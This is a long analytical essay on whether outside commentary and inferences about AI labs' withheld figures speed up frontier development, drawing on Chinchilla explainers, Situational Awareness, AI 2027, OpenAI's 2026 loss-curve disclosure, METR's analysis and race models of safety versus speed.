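DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper on 29 March 2022, and more than one plain-English explanation soon appeared on LessWrong. One post covered only one of DeepMind's three methods, because it was the easiest to follow, and said that nearly every leading lab had been using its compute badly. It explained that a developer could spend the same money training a model of 20 billion parameters on 40% of an archive of the internet or one of 200 billion on 4%. Another post explained that the result made it more tempting to spend money on large models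 because, besides the savings, smaller models were easier to train and more text did not seem hard to find.

A post that argues for spending more is closer to what critics of outside commentary fear than a summary is, but it could save a rival lab very little time. DeepMind had already published a table of how much compute and text each size of model needed, and an engineer planning a large training run had good reason to read it. A good explanation might save that engineer an afternoon. It could save a company months only if nobody there would otherwise have read the paper.

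The blogger nostalgebraist published the best-known explanation that summer, in a post called "chinchilla's wild implications". It used DeepMind's formula to illustrate the idea that labs might be running out of training text. Besiroglu and colleagues, who later corrected the formula's constants, call the post popular and point out that it relied on the faulty ones.

| Model | Constants | Loss added by limited size | Loss added by limited text |
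|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Published in 2022 | 0.052 | 0.251 |
| Gopher | Corrected | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | Published in 2022 | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| Chinchilla | Corrected | 0.081 | 0.075 |

With either set of constants, a lack of training text was the main limit on Gopher, so the post's readers learned something true about the models of the time. But the published constants also implied that Chinchilla was short of text, when its size and its data were about equally limiting. A developer who trusted those constants would have used about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which for the same compute means a model about half as large trained on nearly twice as much text. That model would have had a slightly higher loss than the best one for that budget but cost less to run, so it isn't clear whether the error would have helped or hurt the developer.

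Besiroglu and colleagues name three research teams that used the same figures as the blogger, one of them to estimate the carbon footprint of training. The error came from DeepMind, and people who read its paper directly picked it up too.

A magazine reaches people who don't read technical forums. The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) appeared on 11 June, about two weeks before Epoch's official launch. It included a chart, titled "The blessings of scale", of the computing used to train AI systems from the 1950s to Google's PaLM. The magazine credited the data to a paper by Sevilla and colleagues and to the website Our World in Data. The commenter ofer cited the chart's title to Epoch as a sign that its work might get people excited.

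Other parts of the article were probably more exciting than the chart. *The Economist* reported that venture capitalists had put a record $115 billion into AI companies the year before, that Microsoft's chief technology officer spent 80% of his time on large models, and that Nvidia executives were talking about models that would cost a billion dollars to train. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine that AI models had "become predictable to develop". An investor or minister reading the article would have learned that rivals were already spending, which is a stronger reason to act than the chart. The article also reported the investor Ian Hogarth's complaint that the industry was building a supercar before it had invented the steering wheel, and it covered bias, the concentration of power and the fear of losing control.

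The magazine reported that Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company each had several large models by then. In the earlier formula, r was high because the article reached many powerful readers, but u was low for the biggest developers because they were already convinced. Any effect on the pace of AI had to come through investors, governments and smaller companies. An engineer would have learned nothing useful from the article, which described GPT-2's training data as 7,000 unpublished works of fiction when OpenAI had collected web pages. The strongest part of the case for harm through readability is therefore the article's reach, and the weakest is its consequences, because no reader has publicly said that the chart led them to increase a budget.

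### Borrowed confidence

A manager who can't judge a paper on scaling can often judge the person recommending it. Suppose the manager thinks a giant model has a 10% chance of paying for itself, and would fund one if the chance were 25%. An enthusiastic post by a stranger should hardly change that estimate, because enthusiasts write such posts whether or not they are right. But suppose a respected engineer known for dismissing fads endorses scaling, and the manager thinks such a person is four times as likely to do so when scaling works as when it doesn't. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a 31% chance, so the company funds the model even though nobody making the decision has followed the maths.

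Relying on endorsements can also make a manager more confident than the evidence justifies. If three respected people endorse scaling and the manager counts each of them separately, the chance rises to 88%. But if all three formed their view by reading the same OpenAI paper, their endorsements together provide little more evidence than one would. A less rational motive for relying on endorsements is that a manager whose project fails can blame a famous adviser more easily than a graph.

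The two obvious places to look for this effect are works that former OpenAI employees wrote or co-wrote. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI was plausible by 2027, and that the US government would end up running the project to build it. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how a race to build AGI could go wrong. Both came out long after the big labs had committed to scaling, so they were most likely to persuade investors and officials.

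Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner's essay went viral, whereas most long essays on AI risk are forgotten after a short debate on forums like LessWrong. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act. Aaronson was predicting how a hypothetical reader would respond, so his remark does not show that the essay had influence, although people have repeated it as evidence that it did.

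Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure that he examined had come true or were on course. Most of the political proposals had gone nowhere or been reversed:

- The labs had not merged.
- Congress had not provided trillions of dollars.
- The democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition.
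- The government had not used its emergency production powers for the project.
- Export controls had become looser.

Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the verdict is provisional. The successful forecasts don't show that the essay had influence, because chip orders and data centres would have grown without it. The failed proposals are some evidence that it had little, since more of what Aschenbrenner proposed should have happened if officials had taken their policy from him. But officials could still have absorbed his sense of urgency and ignored his plan.

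The clearest consequence is the money Aschenbrenner raised. He set up a hedge fund with the same name as the essay, and by October 2025 Fortune was describing it as a $1.5 billion fund. Wealthy people had invested large sums with him, presumably in part because the essay had impressed them. The link between that money and faster training runs is remote. When a hedge fund buys existing shares, the money goes to whoever sold them, and the company gains only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital later. By then AI companies also had plenty of other investors.

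*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the essay on different grounds. It calls his account "performative", meaning that describing AI as a contest between nations helps to turn it into one. The argument draws on Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments tended to treat threats to human survival as matters of national security, even where they could have treated them as a danger to everyone. On this view, the essay matters more for legitimising a race than for anything it teaches about scaling. The mechanism is plausible, but Washington had already treated China as a technological rival for over a decade. Attributing the framing to one author would require evidence that officials got it from him.

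*AI 2027* has the better record of high-level readers. The *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo at length that May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In another interview that month, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some people who hoped the scenario would build support for a pause saw this as a failure. Others thought it remarkable that one piece of writing had got a vice-president to discuss a pause at all. Vance's remarks do not show whether reading the scenario changed anything he did, or whether it made him keener to slow down or to win.

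There is even less evidence about Chinese readers. Chinese developers had been announcing models on the scale of GPT-3 since 2021, so neither work could have introduced them to scaling. If either work changed anything in China, it was probably their view of American intentions. No Chinese developer has linked either work to a decision about training.

Recruits might be easier to trace than budgets, since researchers like to explain how they entered the field. The fullest account is Gwern's own. In the mid-2000s he read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once computers were powerful enough, somebody would find the right algorithms. He thought the idea "ludicrous". He later followed the blog of Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. Legg extended the same trends and predicted human-level AI by about 2030, but Gwern still did not believe it. He changed his mind gradually,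 as neural networks kept growing and working, and regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test.

Essays failed to convert him for some fifteen years, but they affected how he interpreted later evidence. When an image classifier beat its rivals in 2012, he asked himself whether this was an isolated success or what those writers had predicted, and he could ask only because he had read them. An argument that persuades nobody when it appears can reduce the amount of evidence a reader needs later. Similarly, an essay might have no effect at a company for two years, then help an executive see a rival's product as the start of a trend instead of a fluke. The essay and the product would share the credit, and a historian would have trouble separating their effects.

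### Who is speaking

Very few writers can make readers more confident in an idea by endorsing it. Someone has probably already proposed the next great advance in AI, and hardly anyone has listened, because strangers make such claims all the time. The same proposal could have a large effect if it came from a prominent scientist giving a keynote, someone who controls research funding, or an unusually gifted explainer. The worry about legitimation therefore doesn't apply to most people who post on forums, but the few writers whom managers and ministers read bear more responsibility.

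Gwern thinks outsiders have even less influence over how AI turns out. He told Patel that the influence of someone without a job at a leading lab or one of a handful of other key positions "rounds off to 0", except through writing text that future models will learn from. Parfit's warning about rounding small chances down to zero applies here too. But if the best-known outside writer on scaling thinks outsiders have so little influence, an unknown one should be slow to assume they have much.

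Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, attacks the habit of secrecy more broadly. Beren joined the AI alignment community believing that it should keep dangerous ideas quiet, and came to think that it did so far too often. He would call an idea an information hazard only with strong evidence that it passes four tests:

- It advances AI capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading conference.
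- It works on real systems at scale.
- People in machine learning do not already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

Beren's main complaint is that secrecy prevents correction. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to share never hears that it is old or wrong. Beren says he often heard people describe their ideas as extremely hazardous, but when they told him the idea, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Claiming to hold a dangerous secret also brings status, and nobody can check the claim. He compares this, in an analogy he admits is uncharitable, to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them.

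Beren thinks this habit comes from a "great man" theory of progress, in which one genius has the decisive idea. He thinks science depends instead on many people building on one another's work. If new advances in machine learning had been shared only with the experts of 2012, most of the people who have since contributed would never have entered the field. Secrecy therefore hurts safety research more than it hurts the labs, which have more researchers and share results more freely.

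Other people who work on alignment dispute the history. Their favourite counterexample is Claude Shannon's information theory, because he seems to have worked out its central results while nobody else was close. The transistor supports Beren's view better, since several groups were already trying to make one. The difference seems to be whether people can see a problem to solve. Before Shannon, engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of channel, so they were not looking for a general theory. Writing about scaling was closer to Shannon's situation in 2018, when few people saw a question there. By mid-2022 it had moved closer to the transistor's, and anyone who held back an essay could expect several others to publish one.

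Beren's tests also fit techniques better than commentary. An explanation of Chinchilla fails the novelty test as soon as DeepMind's paper is out, even if it persuades many executives, and an essay that makes scaling respectable contains no technique at all. So he has a strong case against keeping quiet about published methods and against treating a clever guess as a dangerous secret, but he doesn't really address the worry that a famous writer could persuade a hesitant board. He also says he isn't arguing for sharing everything, and that anyone who has discovered a way to make training a hundred times faster should generally keep it to themselves.

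### Writing that discourages

Outside commentary can reduce enthusiasm for scaling as well as increase it. When OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, some of the first outside responses, including Ryan Carey's, were about how soon that growth would have to stop. Later that year, Ben Garfinkel argued that the trend could even be a reason to expect slower progress. If recent advances had depended on rapidly rising budgets, they would slow once budgets could rise no further.

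In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated when OpenAI's compute trend would reach its physical limit. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and assumed that each chip lasts three years. On OpenAI's trend, a model finished at the end of 2025 would need every AI chip in the world's data centres to run continuously for three years, starting at the end of 2022. Because demand doubles every 3.4 months on that trend, even ten times as many chips would delay the limit by only about 11 months.

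The sceptics were right that the pace of scaling could not last, but the slower growth that followed was enough to produce GPT-4 and everything after it. Their analysis might have led a reader to conclude that scaling was nearly over and invest elsewhere, though no developer has said that a sceptical analysis made it cut a budget. Such analyses can even backfire, because calculating when the money will run out also involves calculating how much is left, as Jones did in 2020.

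If optimistic essays sped up the labs' work, pessimistic ones may have slowed it. The net effect of outside commentary is the difference between the two, which could be smaller than either effect alone.

### How to tell whether an essay mattered

To show that an essay changed a developer's plans, a historian would have to rule out two more obvious causes, a product that people could try for themselves and a rival's success. The strongest evidence from timing would be a company that saw GPT-3 and did nothing, then read an essay and approved a large model before any competitor announced one and before ChatGPT came out. For most of the big developers, this could only have happened in the year or so after the summer of 2020. Even then, the excitement over GPT-3's demonstrations that July makes it hard to credit an essay alone for a decision made that autumn.

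Documents from the time, such as a budget proposal, slides for a board meeting, or emails between an engineer and the person who controlled the money, would help show whether the essay influenced a decision. A citation alone is not enough, because people often add a respected name to a decision they have already made. The evidence would be more convincing if managers turned down a proposal, somebody circulated the essay, and the same managers then approved nearly the same proposal with the essay's argument in it. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public years later.

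The people who made the decision could also say what they would have done otherwise. Geoffrey Irving gave this kind of evidence about a rival's model when he told Cottier how GPT-3 had affected DeepMind. A similar statement about Gwern's essay from someone who controlled a budget in 2020 would be better evidence than any count of page views. It would be stronger still if it gave a date and came from someone with no wish to flatter Gwern.

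Comparing companies whose leaders did and did not read an essay would probably settle very little, because too few developers have the money to scale, and leaders who read such essays are likely to be more interested in scaling already. If ten unconvinced companies read an essay and each has a 10% chance of acting because of it, there is a 35% chance that none does. In that case, even a researcher with perfect information about all ten would find no effect. If each company's chance is 1%, the researcher would find no effect 90% of the time.

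## What changes when labs disclose only part of what they know

People who explained Chinchilla, or who argued from GPT-3's price, could say that a rival's engineers had access to the same numbers. That defence covers only what a lab has published, and since 2023 the leading labs have published much less. It doesn't cover an outsider's estimate of a figure that a lab decided to withhold.

### The labs stop publishing

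In December 2022, Ben Cottier was 70% confident that in every following year the top three developers of language models would be more secretive than they were then. He thought their reasons for secrecy would grow stronger as the models improved: keeping a lead, protecting commercial property, preventing misuse, and avoiding regulation by attracting less attention.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". That month Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

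OpenAI showed that scaling laws still worked by accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But its chart of the results gave each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the curve continued a long way past GPT-3 and could not tell how far.

Outsiders soon supplied the missing scale. That July SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their rated speed. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training compute was about

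25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's database has nearly the same figure, which is about 70 times GPT-3's compute and nine times that of Google's PaLM. A manager at Google who wondered whether OpenAI had a better method or had simply spent more could now see that spending was a large part of the answer. OpenAI had withheld the number partly to keep competitors from working this out. But the arithmetic was easy, and the leak mattered more. Google may also have known already, since the big labs hire each other's staff.

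### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A chart in the announcement showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute to train the model and as the model used more compute to answer. Neither compute axis had numbers. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of that year's contest, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

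OpenAI said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but not which algorithm it used, how it rewarded the model or where the practice problems came from. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage. Rivals learned that the approach worked and kept improving with more compute, which is the sort of secret Norbert Wiener thought most valuable. They still had to find out how to do it.

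DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, about level with the full version of o1.

The training algorithm was DeepSeek's own. The lab had introduced it in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a program gives each answer a reward r, and the answer's score is

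A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose that 4 answers out of 16 are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Because each answer is compared with the group's average, DeepSeek did not need a second large network to estimate how well the model should have done. DeepSeek rewarded an experimental version called R1-Zero only for correct answers and a required format, and the model's contest score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

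In the R1 paper, DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being first to get better results from longer chains of thought and compared its own models with o1 throughout. It did not say that OpenAI's chart had prompted the project or suggested the method. The chart may have raised the project's priority or confirmed that it was worth the money, but DeepSeek released a preview ten weeks after o1 appeared, which suggests that much of the work was under way before o1 came out.

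DeepSeek also reported that it had tried scoring the individual steps of the model's reasoning and using a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go programs, but could not get either to work well at scale. In the autumn of 2024, many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both. A developer who believed them could have lost months, so speculation about a withheld method can slow rivals down as well as help them.

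DeepSeek's R1 paper came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. If an outsider had worked out o1's method and published it on the day of the announcement, a developer who would otherwise have waited for DeepSeek's paper would have gained a little over four months. That is the maximum value of m in the earlier formula.

Once DeepSeek had published its method, explaining how to train a reasoning model became much like explaining Chinchilla. The American labs still didn't disclose how much compute they used for this kind of training. Epoch AI found that progress in AI capabilities had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, on three of the four measures it examined, but could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers. One LessWrong commenter inferred that compute for reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with compute for pretraining (the initial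 training on predicting text) in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5, and that the resulting burst of progress would end once it had caught up. If this is right, it is useful to a rival deciding how to split a budget between the two.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI partly reversed its policy on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss, which Pachocki calls *log-perplexity*, was measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in the models' training data.

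overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), which is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, as a geometric average.

| Loss | What Pachocki associated with it | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, and the first productive chains of thought | 40% |
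| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects | About 50% |

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, set partly by loss, and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out that Pachocki named neither a threshold nor a milestone, and that nobody had said who would check compliance.

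The disclosure is still partial because Pachocki plotted loss against date, which shows how far OpenAI had got by a given month but not what it spent to get there.

### What METR added

Two days later METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until the lines meet in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

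Every number METR used came from OpenAI, and Pachocki had already pointed to a steep acceleration in 2026. METR added the size of the acceleration, an estimate of when it began, and an outside group's opinion that it was striking. These additions were more useful to some readers than to others.

A researcher who trains models at a rival lab gained almost nothing. Anybody with a spreadsheet can fit two lines to 13 points in a few minutes, and people who work on pretraining would have looked at the points first. In the earlier formula, r is close to 1 and u is close to 0 for these readers.

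Officials, journalists and investors gained more. Press coverage had mostly been about Pachocki's proposal; the Deccan Chronicle, for instance, ran a Bloomberg report on it under the headline *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). "Seven times faster" is a different story, which a reader can repeat without knowing what a loss is. An engineer at a slower competitor who wanted a larger budget could also cite the figure, which would be more persuasive coming from METR than from the engineer.

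Forecasters could also do something with two rates that they could not do with the word "steep". Take a model with a loss of 0.76, where Pachocki placed the first groundbreaking mathematics. To reach 0.69, the middle of the range where he expects further transformative abilities, the loss has to fall by 0.07. At the earlier rate this would take more than three years:

0.07 / 0.022 = 3.2 years

At the later rate it would take

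0.07 / 0.156 = 0.45 years, or a little over five months.

The multiple of 7.1 is uncertain. METR puts it between about 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. If the earlier rate stays at 0.022, the five-month figure becomes a range of four to nine and a half months.

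A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly. The line falls by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, but the loss had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models then hardly improved for almost three years. The "0.022 a year" figure therefore averages a quick drop and a long flat stretch. Comparing against the flat stretch alone would have given a much bigger multiple.

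Part of the flat stretch could come from OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o, to a new tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, its loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is cut into 900 longer ones, though the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, real progress around 2024 would look like no progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions this concern, along with the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

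Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index of capabilities nor METR's own bends in early 2026. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, and that gains of this kind raise test scores while barely changing the loss. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A rival who relied on the loss curve alone would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress while it was developing reasoning models.

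### A different reading of the same curve

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argued that public information already explained most of the jump, and that METR should have said so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely known, gw wrote, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before that. On this reading the company fixed a problem, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well. gw did not claim to know that this was true, only that it was the explanation to beat, and called METR's main chart "clickbaity".

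The two readings would lead a competitor to different plans. If AI is speeding up research, OpenAI may keep pulling away, and a competitor might feel pressed to copy its methods at once. If OpenAI was catching up after a period of slow progress, the steep rate can't last, and a lab that never slowed down has little to copy. Anthropic's figures give gw's view some support. Techkoll reports METR's comment that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR added that part of the contrast may be because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so nobody can compare the curves directly.

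To make the case, gw had to work out things OpenAI had not published. gw guessed from the labels on Pachocki's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. That put five or six months between Spud and the later model, enough for the three to four months that outsiders usually estimate for a training run. If these guesses were right, the post in which gw accused METR of exaggerating contained more new information about OpenAI's schedule than METR's analysis did.

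### How others responded

Most public reactions to the disclosure were positive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thanked OpenAI and added that it had shared more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing "at a real cost to itself" and called on Anthropic, Google and other labs to do the same. He thought the data should make people more confident that progress was accelerating. His main reservations about loss as a yardstick were that it leaves out everything after pretraining and that scores from different labs are hard to compare.

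In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) liked the proposed limit but preferred other ways of slowing development. They worried, among other things, that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be worse than its abilities would suggest.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, concluded from OpenAI's chart that pretraining was still worthwhile. He had been telling people this for a year, while most of the attention was on reinforcement learning, and he wrote that one of the closed labs had "finally" released something that backed it up. A competitor that had cut back its pretraining would have been most interested in this conclusion, and could have drawn it from the chart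 on the day it came out, without help from any commentator.

Raschka also wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI had not released that chart, and it would be far more useful to a rival, because it would show what a given budget buys. An outsider could try to build it by pairing Pachocki's losses with independent estimates of compute. Suppose that GPT-4 took eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. If loss follows a power law in compute, the exponent is

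ln(0.99 / 0.91) / ln 8 = 0.041

and ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 9%. If the true ratio was 4, the figure is 13%, and if it was 16, it is 7%. These numbers ignore the loss that no model can remove, and they credit better methods to compute. Two models are too few for a budget, but with a dozen models and careful estimates somebody could recover a fair sketch of a curve that OpenAI chose not to publish.

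Labs also withhold where their gains come from, so Patel and Han (2026) ran their own experiments to find out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a published collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/30,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the labs' private recipes may differ. Still, if the result carries over, a developer with few chips should spend its effort on text.

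The best-documented response came from a competitor and, at least in public, it was to disclose more. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic published a loss curve too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was "responding in kind" and praised OpenAI for sharing data that labs rarely share. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. In his view, labs held to a limit on loss would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Nobody has produced a statement like Kaplan's about an outsider's essay on scaling.

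### Whether openness about progress helps rivals

One commenter in a LessWrong debate raised a serious objection to making AI companies reveal their internal progress, which is that they expected it to speed up competitors greatly. Internal results show which line of research is working, and they help a competitor justify and raise very large sums. If outsiders also get access to the models, competitors can train their own systems on the outputs. The commenter added that the more careful companies may also be the best at guarding their secrets, so required disclosure would do the most harm to the companies one would least like to weaken.

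Defenders of disclosure answered that competitors were already racing about as hard as they could. They said a government with good spies would find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress. They also argued that people in the industry and their investors broadly know what is going on, whereas the public and politicians can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. A separate question, which people in the debate considered very important, is whether a company spends less on safety when rivals are close behind.

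Pachocki's chart contains no method and gives nobody access to a model, so most of what the objector feared does not apply. But Raschka's relief at finally having evidence suggests that the industry did not already know everything. Many people suspected that pretraining was still worthwhile, and they can now show a chart from OpenAI to whoever controls the budget. METR's multiple makes that chart easier to use. Anthropic learned less from the chart, because it had watched its own loss keep falling. If the disclosure sped anybody up, it was most likely a company further behind that had doubted pretraining.

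### A graded rule

How much an outsider adds depends on how much the lab left out.

| What the outsider does | Examples | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Restates a full disclosure | Explaining Chinchilla, or R1's method after January 2025 | Some hours of reading |
| Interprets a partial disclosure | METR's two rates | A conclusion its own staff could have drawn, in a form that persuades others |
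| Infers what the lab withheld | GPT-4's compute; the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning | A fact the lab meant to deny it, if the inference is correct |

The ranking considers only how much new information a piece adds, so a low-ranked piece can still do harm if it reaches many people. A high-ranked piece may not be harmful if the competitor has already run the experiment, or if the inference is wrong and leads people to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

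The rule does mean that one answer no longer covers every case. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla could defend a dataset of training compute by saying that the companies already had a huge incentive to scale. That defense is weaker when the entry is an estimate for GPT-4, because a company can badly want to catch up and still not know how much compute that would take. The writer then has to ask who lacks the number, what they could do with it, and how soon they would have got it otherwise.

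When a lab withholds some information, outsiders can sometimes infer it from what is disclosed. When METR charted the capabilities of Anthropic's models, it was not allowed to share most of the data, and it gave some of the models numbers instead of names. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the numbered models had the same dates as public ones and took them for other versions of the same systems. Their scores differed from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay assumed that a third, Model 4, belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line because of its timing and high score.

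## Whether a better informed rival makes the race more dangerous

Suppose an essay helps a slower competitor and shrinks the leader's advantage by a few weeks. Whether this makes a disaster more likely depends on what the leader would have done with those weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. This risk is greater when the rivals are close behind.

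Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines a developer that needs six more months to make an advanced AI system safe once the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still come first, but one with three months' lead has to give up either the work or the lead. The best Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by seven months on average, which would barely be enough. A safety measure that makes the system run much more slowly creates the same problem. Extra competitors also make it more likely that somebody will go ahead without precautions, and faster progress leaves everyone less time to prepare.

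A smaller lead does no harm if the leader would have used a larger one only to get further ahead, or if the rival is more careful than the leader. Bostrom also thought that information released long before the final stage of the race might well have spread to everyone by then anyway.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the worry into a small mathematical model. Its rules are:

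- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. With e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

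Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others do, and this choice depends on what the teams know about one another. The table assumes full enmity and µ = 3, and its second column gives the rule for two teams.

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses, up to 1 | Risk, two teams | Risk, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ/2 | 0% | 0% |
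| Only its own capability, c | c/2 | 15% | 25% |
| Every team's capability | For the leader, the size of its lead | 30% | 40% |

In the last row, the second team drops all its precautions because it thinks losing is no better than a disaster. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows.

If two teams have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, they choose safety levels of 1.0 and 0.9, the stronger team wins by 1.0 to 0.9, and there is no risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, making them public lowers the risk instead. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows only its own capability, which gives a 50% risk, but if it knows it is 0.9 ahead, the risk falls to 10%.

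Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger when teams are close and reduces it when they are far apart. With µ = 3 and full enmity, it raises the risk on average. If capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so the winner takes risks only when every team is weak, whereas if capabilities are public, it is enough for the top two teams to be close. Armstrong and colleagues called this result an information hazard, but it does not hold everywhere in their model. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, their formulas for two teams give a risk of 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

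### Races that luck can decide

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

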